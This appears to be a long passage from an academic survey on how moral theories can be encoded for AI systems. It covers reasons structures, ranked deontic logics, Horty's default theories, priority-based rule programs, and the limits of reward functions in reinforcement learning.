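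This is Richter's condition with sets of properties in place of options. If the only admissible properties are the weights of the pieces of cake, the polite guest's verdicts violate the condition for the same reason that no ranking of the pieces can represent them. If "largest on offer" is also admissible, his verdicts satisfy the condition.

If any property is admissible, every set of verdicts has a reasons structure. For each option x and context K, we can use the property "the option is x and the context is K", which only x has, and only in K. Whenever x is right in K and y is available there, we let the set containing x's property for K weigh at least as much as the set containing y's. This works for any theory, however arbitrary, but only restates the verdicts, as does building the whole context into the description of each option.

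Dietrich and List accept this consequence and conclude that we need at least a provisional view of which properties could make an option right or wrong before it is useful to ask whether a theory has a reasons structure. They mention naturalness, simplicity and salience to human beings as possible criteria, but do not develop any of them into a test.

Baumann's *Going Algorithmic* discusses a similar problem with restating consequentialist theories as deontological ones. One method is to write a separate command for every verdict, such as "don't kill Jones". Shelly Kagan dismissively compared such lists to a shopping list. Replacing "Jones" with a description that fits only one situation technically turns the command into a principle, but moral theories do not usually consist of principles that specific. Baumann suggests merging commands where the verdicts always agree, for example into a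 ban on torture for its own sake. This has limited use, because some consequentialist theories permit even torture when the alternatives are bad enough. The same trade-off applies to properties, since broader ones explain more but may not fit every verdict.

The choice of admissible properties also affects how many values a theory appears to have. The ban on killing by the chooser is pluralistic because an option can have both "1 death" and "chooser kills". If we treat "1 death, with the chooser as killer" as a single property, and do the same for every other combination, each option has exactly one relevant property and the theory becomes monistic and atomistic. Dietrich and List show that this is possible for any pluralistic theory. Anyone who claims that a theory has several irreducible values therefore needs a reason to reject such combined properties. A programmer has a practical reason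 to prefer some properties, because a program can use only the properties it can detect.

### Are the relevant properties reasons?

Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, regards the framework as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in decision analysis that evaluates each option by its combination of attributes. The framework also lets the relevant attributes change with the context, which is new. Schwarz does not object to it as a model of preferences but doubts that it is a model of reasons.

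Schwarz describes a person who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model in which only the colour of the cup matters will predict the right choice, although the colour is not a reason for it. Swapping the cups would expose the mistake, but only if we can observe what the person then chooses. Schwarz suggests that Dietrich and List could define a relevant property as one that is a reason for the person's preference, but then they could no longer use relevant properties to explain what a reason is. This is a serious problem for a theory of reasons, but a small one for a designer who already knows what a moral theory treats as a reason and only wants to write it down.

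In Schwarz's other example, the fact that it is raining is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But when we describe the outcomes fully, carrying the umbrella is better because the person stays dry. It rains either way, and the rain has no importance of its own. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model the things that ultimately matter, but not the facts that show which option will promote them. For the woman who finds the fallen man, the fact that no ambulance is near is a reason of this second kind. A designer who gave a program a perfect ranking of "leaves an injured person without help" and "breaks a promise" would still have to give it another way to work out that walking on would leave him without help.

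Sher (2019), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, offers a formal model that covers facts such as the rain. As Schwarz, in *Sher on the weight of reasons*, explains, Sher measures the weight of a reason by how much learning it would change the comparison between two acts:

weight of R for A over B = (expected advantage of A over B, given R) − (expected advantage of A over B)

Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1, getting wet has a utility of −10, and the chance of rain is 30 per cent. The expected advantage of carrying the umbrella is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. If it is raining, the advantage is 9, so the weight of the rain as a reason to carry the umbrella is the difference, 7. Sher proves that the weights of two reasons add up if learning either one leaves the weight of the other unchanged, so atomism holds under that condition.

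The formula gives almost no weight to a fact we already expected. If the chance of rain was 95 per cent, the advantage of carrying an umbrella was already 8.5, so the rain has a weight of only 0.5, though it is just as good a reason to carry one. Sher avoids this problem by using special "deliberative" probabilities instead of a person's ordinary beliefs. Sher sets the deliberative probability that murder is wrong "very close to zero", so that its wrongness counts as a strong reason against it. Schwarz finds this bizarre, and objects that we would have to choose the probabilities to fit our judgements about the weights. If so, a designer could not use the formula to discover how much a reason weighs.

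### Doing more than duty requires

Many people think that some acts are good but not required. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bystander can save a child from a burning building, but only by suffering severe burns. Saving the child and standing by both seem permissible. If they are, then under Dietrich and List's formula the two acts' sets of relevant properties must have equal weight.

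Suppose the child is holding a small dog, which the bystander would save too. Standing by still seems permissible, so standing by must also tie with saving both. But saving both outweighs saving only the child, at least if it would be wrong to leave the dog behind for no reason. The weighing relation is therefore not transitive. Dietrich and List use an abstract example with the same structure to show that, for a fixed set of admissible properties, some verdicts require an intransitive relation. They are unsure whether many plausible moral theories require one, but the burning building example suggests that a fairly ordinary belief about self-sacrifice might.

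Dietrich and List also discuss a more lenient formula, under which an option is permissible if no available alternative strictly outweighs it. The designer can then leave the option of standing by unranked against both rescues. It is permissible because nothing outweighs it, and the relation remains transitive. The two formulas are equivalent whenever every pair of sets is comparable.

Another alternative counts how many of the available options each option weighs at least as much as, and permits those with the highest count. It always permits something, which may appeal to a programmer, but it can give terrible results with a weighing relation designed for a different formula. If Jim has to kill one person or two, then under the strict ban neither option weighs at least as much as the other or itself, so both have a count of zero and he may kill two.

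Some object to the lenient formula because saving the child seems better than standing by, not merely hard to compare with it. To address this, Joshua Gert gives each reason two weights, one for how well it justifies an act and one for how strongly it requires an act. Avoiding severe burns can then justify standing by without requiring it. Dietrich and List suggest adding a function that selects, from the permissible options in each context, those that a saint or hero would choose. If it selects only the rescue, the rescue goes beyond duty, while standing by remains permissible. A designer would have to specify this function separately, since the weighing relation that makes both options permissible does not determine which a hero would choose.

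## How does a program reach a verdict from a ranked list of rules?

The program for the fallen man could compare the options easily because each had exactly one of the two ranked properties. With a longer list, an option can break several rules at once, or the program may have to act after someone has already broken the most important rule. Logicians have studied what a ranked list implies in such cases as part of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

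### Ranking situations by their properties

Van Benthem, Grossi and Liu (2011), in *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, use a ranked list of properties to rank whole situations. Situation t is at least as good as situation s if t has every property on the list that s has. They define what ought to be the case as whatever holds in all the best situations.

This method ranks every pair of situations only if the list is nested, meaning that any situation with one of the properties also has all those below it. Most everyday lists are not nested. For these, *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences* (van Benthem and Liu, 2010) describes a lexicographic comparison. We go down the list to the first property that only one of the two situations has, and the situation that has it is better.

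Suppose the list for the woman on her way to lunch has "the man gets help" first and "she keeps her promise" second.

| Rank | The man gets help | She keeps her promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

Both properties hold in the best situation, so ideally she ought to help and keep her promise. If she cannot do both, we remove the first row, and in the best remaining situation she helps and breaks her promise. Logicians write this kind of conditional obligation as O(φ | ψ), which means that φ holds in all the best situations among those where ψ is true.

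We can get the same four ranks from a nested list with three properties: "both hold", "the man gets help" and "at least one holds". In *Normal Forms for Priority Graphs*, van Benthem and Grossi (2011) prove that formats of this kind are equivalent in general, so a programmer can use whichever is easier to write.

A priority graph generalizes a ranked list by allowing some properties to be unranked against each other. In a graph, situation x is at least as good as y if, for every property that y has and x lacks, x has some higher-ranked property that y lacks. Van Benthem and Liu report a theorem that every reflexive and transitive ranking comes from some priority graph. So, as with reasons structures, showing that a graph exists for a ranking does not explain the ranking.

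A program chooses actions rather than situations, so it also has to predict where each action leads. *A logic for instrumental obligation* (Yan and He, 2025) combines a priority order with a causal model for this purpose. In its example, John can lose weight by exercising or by taking pills, and avoiding side effects ranks above losing weight. The causal model predicts that exercise leads only to weight loss, while the pills also cause side effects, so John ought to exercise in order to lose weight.

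### Duties that apply after a wrong

A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the duty to apologise, applies once someone has broken another duty. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that these obligations cause problems for simple deontic logics. In the version of his example that van Benthem and colleagues discuss, Smith ought not to rob Jones, but he does. Smith ought to be punished if he robs Jones, and ought not to be punished if he doesn't.

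Standard deontic logic has a single operator O, which means "it ought to be that". If r means "Smith robs Jones" and p means "Smith is punished", the first two sentences become O¬r and r, where ¬ means "not". Each of the other two can be translated in two ways, depending on whether O applies to the whole conditional or only to its second half, and none of the four combinations works.

| If he robs | If he does not rob | Problem |
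|---|---|---|
| r → Op | ¬r → O¬p | The second conditional follows from r alone |
| O(r → p) | O(¬r → ¬p) | The first conditional follows from O¬r alone |
| r → Op | O(¬r → ¬p) | Smith both ought and ought not to be punished |
| O(r → p) | ¬r → O¬p | Both conditionals follow from the first two sentences |

This logic counts "if A then B" as true whenever A is false. Once we know that Smith robbed Jones, any statement beginning "if he did not rob Jones" is true, including "if he did not rob Jones, he ought to get a medal". The problem with the fourth combination is that its two conditionals add nothing. No contradiction follows from it, although Van Benthem and colleagues describe it as contradictory, like the third.

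A ranked list avoids all four problems. Suppose the first property is "no robbery and no punishment", and the second is "Smith is punished if and only if he robs Jones". The best situations have no robbery and no punishment. Among the situations with a robbery, the best are those with punishment. So O(¬r), O(p | r) and O(¬p | ¬r) are all true, and none makes another redundant. The robbery rules out some situations without changing the ranking.

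The method can handle several levels of wrongdoing. In an example from James Forrester, a legal system forbids murder but treats violent murder as worse than gentle murder. The ranked list has two properties: "Smith does not murder Jones", then "if Smith murders Jones, he does it gently". If Smith is going to murder Jones, the verdict is that he ought to do it gently. If he is going to do it violently, the list ranks all the remaining situations as equally bad, so it gives no further guidance until someone adds a third property.

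A program can give bad instructions if it treats the wrong facts as settled. In the robbery case, the best situations in which Smith is punished are those in which he robbed Jones, so O(r | p) is also true: given that Smith is punished, he ought to have robbed Jones. Van Benthem and colleagues accept this result, which makes sense as a statement about which situations are best but would be absurd as an instruction to someone who has been wrongly punished. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, add a notion of necessity to rankings of this kind, partly to separate obligations within a given context from ordinary conditional ones.

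Two lists can also conflict. Suppose one legal code requires murderers to kill gently, another requires them to kill quickly, and no method is both gentle and quick. Van Benthem and colleagues merge the codes into a priority graph that ranks one situation at least as high as another only if both codes do. Not murdering is still best, but gentle and quick murder are now incomparable, so the graph represents the dilemma without resolving it.

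### Reasons that set the priorities

The philosopher John Horty's default theories rank rules of inference instead of properties. A default rule has the form X → Y, meaning that X is normally a reason to conclude Y, but a stronger reason can defeat it. A default theory consists of the known facts, a set of default rules and a partial order that gives some rules priority over others.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, applies this to a robot that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People may be on the bridge, where the robot could knock them into the river, and others may already be drowning. The robot has two rules:

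- **Bridge rule:** if someone is on the bridge, do not push them off.
- **Rescue rule:** if someone is in the water, rescue them.

To find its obligations, the robot looks for a set of rules it can consistently accept. Each rule in the set must pass three tests. It must be triggered, meaning that its condition holds. It must not be conflicted, meaning that the facts and the accepted conclusions do not rule out its conclusion. It must not be defeated, meaning that no triggered rule of higher priority has an incompatible conclusion. Horty calls a set a proper scenario if it contains exactly the rules that pass all three tests.

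Suppose someone is drowning, another person blocks the bridge, and the robot cannot obey both the rescue rule and the bridge rule. If neither rule has priority, there are two proper scenarios, each containing only one of the rules. If the rescue rule has priority, it defeats the bridge rule, so the only proper scenario contains the rescue rule and the robot ought to go to the rescue.

When two proper scenarios support incompatible actions, we can say that the robot ought to do each of them, or only that it ought to do one or the other. Dargasz's robot uses the second reading and picks a scenario at random, so that it does not stand still while someone drowns.

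In Horty's fixed priority theories, the order of the rules is the same in every context. In his variable priority theories, the conclusion of a default rule can also be that one rule has priority over another. For example, a designer could add the rule "if the person in the water is wearing a life jacket, the bridge rule has priority over the rescue rule". The robot would then work out which rule has priority in the same way as it works out what to do.

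### A robot that learns its priorities

In Dargasz's robot, the way priority works is fixed, but the robot learns the order of its rules from feedback. It starts without any moral rules. When it does something wrong, a "moral judge" (another program in the experiments, though it could be a person) names the duty the robot neglected and the fact that gave rise to that duty. The robot adds the corresponding rule if it is new, and ranks it above all the rules it had just been following. The published algorithm has no step for removing a ranking, so if a judge changed their mind, two rules could each end up ranked above the other.

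When a duty sets a goal, such as rescuing someone, the robot hands control to a policy learned by reinforcement learning. When a duty sets a constraint, such as not pushing anyone, the robot continues its delivery but uses a filter, called a shield, to block actions that seem likely to violate the constraint. The shield works best if it is active during training. In a test where a person permanently blocked one of two bridges, a robot trained without the shield kept trying to cross the blocked bridge and made none of its 1,000 deliveries. A robot trained with the shield used the other bridge and made all 1,000.

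In the main experiment, the judge taught the robot to put rescue first. Over 1,000 test episodes, the robot delivered every package and carried out a rescue in all 631 episodes in which someone ended up in the water. Its two duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, as its priority order required.

For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent on a single weighted total of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. This agent also made every delivery and rescued people in every episode where someone fell in, but it never pushed anyone. It had time to wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the drowning person.

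The priority order only partly caused the pushing. Dargasz defines two duties as conflicting if no single next action satisfies both. The rescue duty allows only the action chosen by the rescue policy, which is trained to be as fast as possible, so waiting counts as failing to rescue even if the robot would still arrive in time. If the duty had been to reach the person before they drown, waiting would have satisfied both rules and the robot would not have needed a priority order.

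### Bench-Capon's ordering of values

Bench-Capon proposes agents that rank values, such as life and pleasure, and choose between actions by comparing arguments. An agent has an argument for an action if it would promote a value, and an argument against it if it would demote one. Other arguments can challenge these, for example by denying that the action would have the expected effect. When arguments based on different values conflict, the agent's ranking determines which one wins.

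A designer can rule out some vices by restricting how the agent ranks its own needs against other people's. Bench-Capon calls it selfish to put one's own less basic need above someone else's more basic need. The ant would do this if it let the grasshopper starve so that it could enjoy a feast.

Unlike a fixed list of rules, this method can use arguments the designer did not anticipate. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun and threatens to shoot the ant unless it shares. An ant with a rule against feeding the idle would refuse and die. Bench-Capon's ant can accept the threat as a new argument for sharing, based on the value of its own life, without a new rule about guns. But the grasshopper may be lying, so the ant also needs a way to decide which arguments to believe.

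This approach differs most from one in which the designer removes every forbidden action from the agent's options. Removing actions is simple and reliable in a small, closed system such as an electronic auction. But a driver that could never cross to the wrong side of the road would be unable to do so to avoid a pedestrian. Bench-Capon concludes that an ethical agent must sometimes be able to consider breaking a rule.

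### Counting violations by priority level

In *Formal Raising*, the computer scientists Drechsler and Plump (2026) give a procedure simple enough to follow by hand. They want to build explicit moral rules into AI training from the beginning and outline several ways to do so, but they have implemented only a short C program that compares actions whose morally relevant features are already labelled.

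Each rule has a violation predicate, which is 1 if an action violates the rule and 0 if it does not. It also has a priority number and a label saying whether it is hard, meaning that no ordinary rule can override it. To compare two actions, the program takes these steps:

1. If only one action violates a hard rule, choose the other.
2. Otherwise, start at the highest priority level and count how many rules at that level each action violates.
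3. If the counts differ, choose the action with the lower count and stop. If they are equal, go down to the next level.
4. If the counts are equal at every level, report that the rules do not decide between the actions.

In Drechsler and Plump's main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Protection of life has priority 100 and truthfulness has priority 50. Telling the attacker the truth would endanger a life, while giving false information would be a lie.

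| Level | Tell the truth | Give false information |
|---|---|---|
| **100: protection of life** | 1 | 0 |
| **50: truthfulness** | 0 | 1 |

The counts differ at level 100, so the program chooses the lie and never compares the counts at level 50. Nobody had to write an exception that allows lying to save a life. The program can still report to its user that the lie violates truthfulness. Only the order of the priorities matters, so priorities of 51 and 50 would produce the same verdict.

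The number of violations matters when several rules share a priority level. Suppose an assistant program has promised to keep its user's illness secret, and a colleague asks why the user is away. It can lie, or it can tell the truth, which would disclose private information and break the promise. Drechsler and Plump's table puts truthfulness at 50, privacy at 40 and commitments at 30, so the program tells the truth. If a designer puts all three rules at 50, lying violates one rule and telling the truth violates two, so the program lies. If the designer then combines privacy and commitments into a single rule about keeping confidences, each option violates one rule and the options tie. How finely the designer divides the rules can therefore change the verdict, even when the priority level stays the same.

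A hard rule can also override a rule with a higher priority number. The example code gives non-discrimination a priority of 80 and labels it hard. Because the program checks hard rules first, non-discrimination overrides protection of life, which has a priority of 100. The program would reject a discriminatory action that saves someone's life in favor of a non-discriminatory action that lets them die. Some designers might want this, but a reader who saw only the priority numbers would expect the opposite.

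Drechsler and Plump want the program to report ties because an arbitrary choice would make the rules seem to settle more cases than they do. A reported tie can prompt a person to decide or to add a rule. Reporting ties works better for a system that can wait for an answer than for a robot beside a drowning person, where Dargasz's random choice may be safer.

### When the stakes change

A strict priority order ignores how much is at stake, as with the woman's four promises. In Drechsler and Plump's program, an action either endangers human life or does not, so endangering one person and endangering a thousand both count as one violation at level 100. If the action that endangers one person also involves a lie and the two are otherwise equal, the program will choose to endanger the thousand. Similarly, once the judge has told Dargasz's robot to put rescue first in one conflict, the robot does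 so in every later conflict between the same two rules, however much time it has left.

A designer could respond by adding rules, for example by putting "do not endanger more than a hundred people" above "do not endanger anyone", much as Forrester's legal system distinguishes violent murder from gentle murder. The program would then endanger one person rather than a thousand, but it would still treat endangering two people and endangering ninety as equally bad. Each further distinction needs another rule, and someone has to choose the thresholds. Variable priorities are more flexible because a fact about the stakes can change which rule comes first, but the designer still has to anticipate which facts should change the order.

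Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a single total order may be too rigid, and suggest thresholds, partial orders and priorities that depend on context. They also defend the total order as transparent, because anyone who disagrees with a verdict can find the level that decided it and argue about that level. This transparency helps an institution that has to justify its decisions, but it does not reduce the danger to the thousand people.

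### From a real act to a symbol

The procedures in this section require someone to first describe the situation in the program's terms. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user towards a decision. The program will reject this if the person describes it as manipulation, but if they describe it as merely giving advice, the program may approve it without any error in its reasoning. The program cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation, which is the difficult part of the moral judgement.

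Similarly, in the attacker example, giving false information counts as safe only if someone predicts that the attacker will believe it. Protection of life forbids "substantial" danger, so someone also has to decide how likely a death must be before the predicate changes from 0 to 1. This decision matters especially under a strict priority order, because a small change in the estimated risk can add or remove a violation at the highest level.

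Two parties can agree on the rules and their order but still disagree about what counts as following them. In two cases, the reasoning of Dargasz's robot matched the judge's, but its behaviour did not. The judge thought that the duty not to push people meant staying off the bridge while anyone was on it. The robot had learned only to avoid collisions, so it walked onto the bridge and stopped short of the other person. The judge also expected the robot to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to whoever was closest.

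Drechsler and Plump reply that formal verification always has this limit. A proof that a computer chip works is a proof about a model of the chip, and it is useful even though the model may be wrong. The comparison holds only in part, because engineers can measure whether a chip matches its model, and there is no similar measurement for whether a remark was manipulative. Drechsler and Plump also suggest that a language model could translate written policies into formal rules, which human experts would then approve. This would help with writing the rules, but a person or program would still have to judge whether words such as "manipulate" apply to each new conversation.

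Legislators face the same difficulty and deliberately leave part of it unsolved. Bench-Capon points out that they use vague terms such as "reasonable cause" because they cannot foresee every case, and courts then decide what the terms mean in light of the facts. A program with a ranked list of rules also needs some way to interpret those rules in each case, because the ranking cannot do this.

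## What can a reward function say about right and wrong?

A ranked list contains only the rules that someone thought to write. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, objected that the logic-based agents of the time could not learn new moral rules or act sensibly while unsure which rules were right. They proposed representing what is ethical as a reward function that the agent is uncertain about.

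### Cake or Death

Their first example comes from Stuart Armstrong, whose post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that is uncertain about its values and is meant to learn the right ones. The agent can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion which of these is ethical. It initially assigns equal probability to baking and killing being the ethical choice. It earns 1 for baking if baking is ethical, 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and 0 otherwise.

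| Plan | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bake at once** | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Kill at once** | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **Ask, then act on the answer** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The agent asks because asking has the highest expected total. In Armstrong's version, the agent maximizes an average of the possible moral functions, weighted by how likely each one seems at the time. New information changes this average, so the agent may have a reason to avoid it. Abel and colleagues instead treat the true function as a hidden but fixed fact about the environment. New information can then change the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant.

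The sensible result depends on the numbers. The table does not include discounting. Asking takes one step, so a discount factor γ makes its value 2γ, and if γ is below 0.75, the agent kills three people without asking. It also kills them if there is nobody to ask, because the designer set no penalty for killing wrongly. With a penalty of 3 for that mistake, killing at once would have an expected total of 0, and an agent with nobody to ask would bake.

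In the paper's other example, a robot has to fetch an object from a burning room without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The paper values the long way round the fire at 5.7 in either case. It values the short way through the fire at 6.5 if the owner cares more about the object and −11 if the owner cares more about the robot. The penalty for asking is 0.5, and the paper concludes that the robot should ask. But if the two preferences are equally likely, asking is worth (6.5 + 5.7)/2 − 0.5 = 5.6 even without discounting, so the robot does slightly better by taking the long way without asking. It should ask only if the designer sets the penalty below 0.4.

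### Which moral terms apply to which part of the agent?

*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) examines what it could mean to call a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour moral. It matches four categories of moral terms from philosophy to the parts of such an agent.

| Category | Examples | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| **Deontic** | Right, wrong, required | Actions and policies |
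| **Evaluative** | Good, bad, better | Actions, policies and rewards |
| **Fittingness** | Justified, appropriate | Actions and policies |
| **Reason-based** | Reason for, reason against | Rewards |

Rewards come in degrees, while right and wrong do not, so a reward of −1 cannot simply mean "wrong". An action with a negative reward is bad when considered alone, but it is right if it belongs to the policy with the highest total reward. In Aesop's fable, for example, working in summer earns −1 but is the right action at a discount factor of 0.9.

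Treating a reward as a reason is more awkward. The woman who finds the fallen man has one kind of reason to stay and another kind to leave. A single number for staying records only the balance between them, not the broken promise that would explain why she still owes her friend an apology.

On this analysis, we can call behaviour moral only by reference to a reward function that represents morality and nothing else. Knoks and Slavkovik approve of Cake or Death in this respect, though they find its moral theory odd because killing three people is right in one of its states. They also object that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, since the agent chose it to maximize expected reward. This objection seems too strong, because the agent does the right thing in either case by asking first. If it acted at once, it would do the right thing only if it guessed correctly.

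### A Pac-Man that avoids eating ghosts

In *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play the arcade game Pac-Man without eating ghosts, although eating a scared ghost earns points. To get examples of good behaviour, they first trained a player on the game's points with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from that player's behaviour, and trained a "constrained" policy on this reward function. Finally, another algorithm learned to switch between the constrained policy and one trained only to score points.

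An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), lists the four events that the inferred function covers.

| Event | Game points | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Eating a dot** | 10 | 0.003 |
| **Winning** | 500 | 0.551 |
| **Eating a ghost** | 200 | −0.971 |
| **Losing** | −500 | −0.234 |

Knoks and Slavkovik deny that the inferred function is a moral standard, because it mixes the ban on eating ghosts with the aim of winning. If it were a moral standard, losing would be about a quarter as wrong as eating a ghost. A player who lost five games without eating a ghost could then have behaved worse than a player who ate one.

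The example player avoided both eating ghosts and losing, and nothing in its behaviour shows which of these it avoided for a moral reason. A designer could keep only the number for eating ghosts, but a person has to decide that this is the moral one. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) avoids the problem by starting from an explicit norm of benevolence and treating compliance with it as an objective separate from the score. The resulting agent also refrains from eating ghosts.

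### Penalties as prices

An agent will accept a penalty if it gains more than the penalty takes away. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 point in the round whatever the other player does. If the penalty for defecting is 0.5, the agent still comes out 0.5 ahead and defects, but a penalty of 5 would leave it 4 behind, so it cooperates. If we multiply the game's points by ten, defecting gains 10 and a penalty of 5 no longer prevents it.

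A penalty that is large enough for one round may also be too small for a repeated game. Suppose the other player cooperates forever if the agent defects in the first round, and defects forever if it does not. The agent then gains 1 point immediately and 2 points in every later round by defecting once and then cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total gain is 1 + 18 = 19 points, which far outweighs a penalty of 5.

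For this game we can calculate a penalty that always prevents defection. The best possible total is 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 points and the worst is 10, so no defection can gain more than 30. An agent with a penalty of 31 will therefore never choose to defect. Such a penalty resembles a prohibition but differs from one in at least two ways.

One difference is that the agent still accepts some risk of breaking the rule. With a penalty of 31, it will take an action that gains 1 point whenever the chance of breaking the rule is below about 3 per cent. A larger finite penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. An infinite penalty would remove it, but would also make the slightest risk as bad as a certain violation, as with the infinitely bad lie.

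Infinite penalties also fall outside the standard theory of reinforcement learning. Its theorems guarantee that a best policy exists and that an agent can learn it by trial and error, but they require finite rewards. Garrido-Merchán and Lumbreras-Sancho (2023) rely on these theorems in *From computational ethics to morality* and conclude that an objectively best way to act exists. But the theorems apply to any finite reward function. The best policy is utilitarian if the reward covers all of humanity and egoist if it covers only the agent, and the theorems do not help us choose between the two.

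The other difference is that the agent will trade one violation for another. At a discount factor of 0.9, it will break the rule now if this prevents it from breaking the rule twice within the next six rounds, because two penalties six rounds away count as 2 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 1.06 penalties today. Many deontologists would say the agent must not break the rule now, just as Abe must not break his promise to prevent two other broken promises.

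Dargasz observes that moral rewards tend to fit a consequentialist view, because they express morality as values to maximize. Even if a designer penalizes lying itself, the agent will weigh the penalty against other rewards. To prohibit an action outright, the designer has to remove it from the agent's options, as the shield on Dargasz's robot does. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, similarly propose systems that optimize a task while following an ethical framework that limits how they may pursue it.

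### Equal treatment

For some moral standards, no choice of rewards can represent the standard. Suppose a robot treats Ann and then Ben, giving each either the standard treatment or the intensive one. A plan is acceptable if both get the same treatment. The state records only whose turn it is. Let s₁ and i₁ be the rewards for giving Ann the standard and the intensive treatment, and s₂ and i₂ the corresponding rewards for Ben.

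| Ann | Ben | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | s₁ + γs₂ | Yes |
| Intensive | Intensive | i₁ + γi₂ | Yes |
| Standard | Intensive | s₁ + γi₂ | No |
| Intensive | Standard | i₁ + γs₂ | No |

We want both acceptable plans to score higher than both unacceptable ones. If they did, the two acceptable totals would add up to more than the two unacceptable totals. But each pair adds up to s₁ + i₁ + γ(s₂ + i₂). So no reward function of this kind gives the ranking we want, whatever the discount factor. If the two acceptable plans tie for first place, the unacceptable plans tie with them, because the sums are equal.

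The designer can still make one acceptable plan the best. With a reward of 1 for each intensive treatment, 0 for each standard one and γ = 0.9, intensive treatment for both scores 1.9, the unequal plans score 1 and 0.9, and standard treatment for both scores 0. A robot that finds the best plan will treat Ann and Ben equally, but one that doesn't find it may treat them unequally, since both unequal plans outrank the other acceptable one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give this as a reason to care about the whole ranking. Any policy that involves no chance is optimal under some reward function, but agents in complex environments often do not find the optimal policy.

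Adding memory to the state solves the problem. If the state during Ben's turn also records which treatment Ann received, the designer can give a reward of 1 for matching it and 0 for everything else. Both equal plans are then worth γ and both unequal plans are worth 0. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents a more general algorithm that turns a problem whose rewards depend on the past into an equivalent one with ordinary rewards.

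The number of states the robot needs depends on how much of the past matters. For Ann and Ben, the robot has to remember one fact. If a rule depended on the exact sequence of twenty earlier choices between two treatments, the robot would have to distinguish 2²⁰ histories, which is more than a million.

### Tasks that no reward can express

Equal treatment is one case of a more general result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In a summary for general readers, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that may go around a grid either clockwise or anticlockwise,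 as long as it goes all the way around. A Markov reward can't express this task because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

They prove that a reward can rank every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one only if one can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. These tasks fail that condition. For example, moving between the two equal plans for Ann and Ben requires changing one person's treatment first, which makes the plan unequal. The same problem can arise whenever morality permits several complete ways of acting but forbids mixtures of them.

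Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward could express each set. In nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the sets, and the proportion of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The check is fast because it is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, which either finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none.

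The same paper proves that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who does not know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to specify a suitable reward in advance.

A simpler failure also occurs when two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, because they always earn the same total. A virtue ethicist might care about such a difference. Of two people who have never had a chance to steal, one may be honest and the other ready to steal at the first opportunity, but no reward for what they actually do can distinguish between them.

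### The axioms behind a single reward

According to the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, we can think of every goal as maximizing an expected total of rewards. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They start from a designer's preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles over histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms, and they have formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

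| Axiom | Requirement | A moral view that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy are incomparable |
| **Transitivity** | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | "Better than" can form a cycle, as Temkin argues |
| **Independence** | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third never changes which is better | Help whoever has the worst prospects |
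| **Continuity** | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | An absolute ban on killing |
| **Temporal γ-indifference** | Adding the same first step to two histories never reverses which is better | Treat people equally |

Completeness allows ties, but a tie is different from incomparability. If a just outcome and a merciful one were equally good, a slightly more merciful outcome would be better than the just one. Someone who thinks justice and mercy are incomparable can deny that the slight increase in mercy makes the outcome better than the just one. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that a designer who writes a reward function has ruled out this kind of incomparability. They do not recommend giving up rewards, but they want designers to be aware of the assumptions behind a reward function and open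 to other ways of describing goals.

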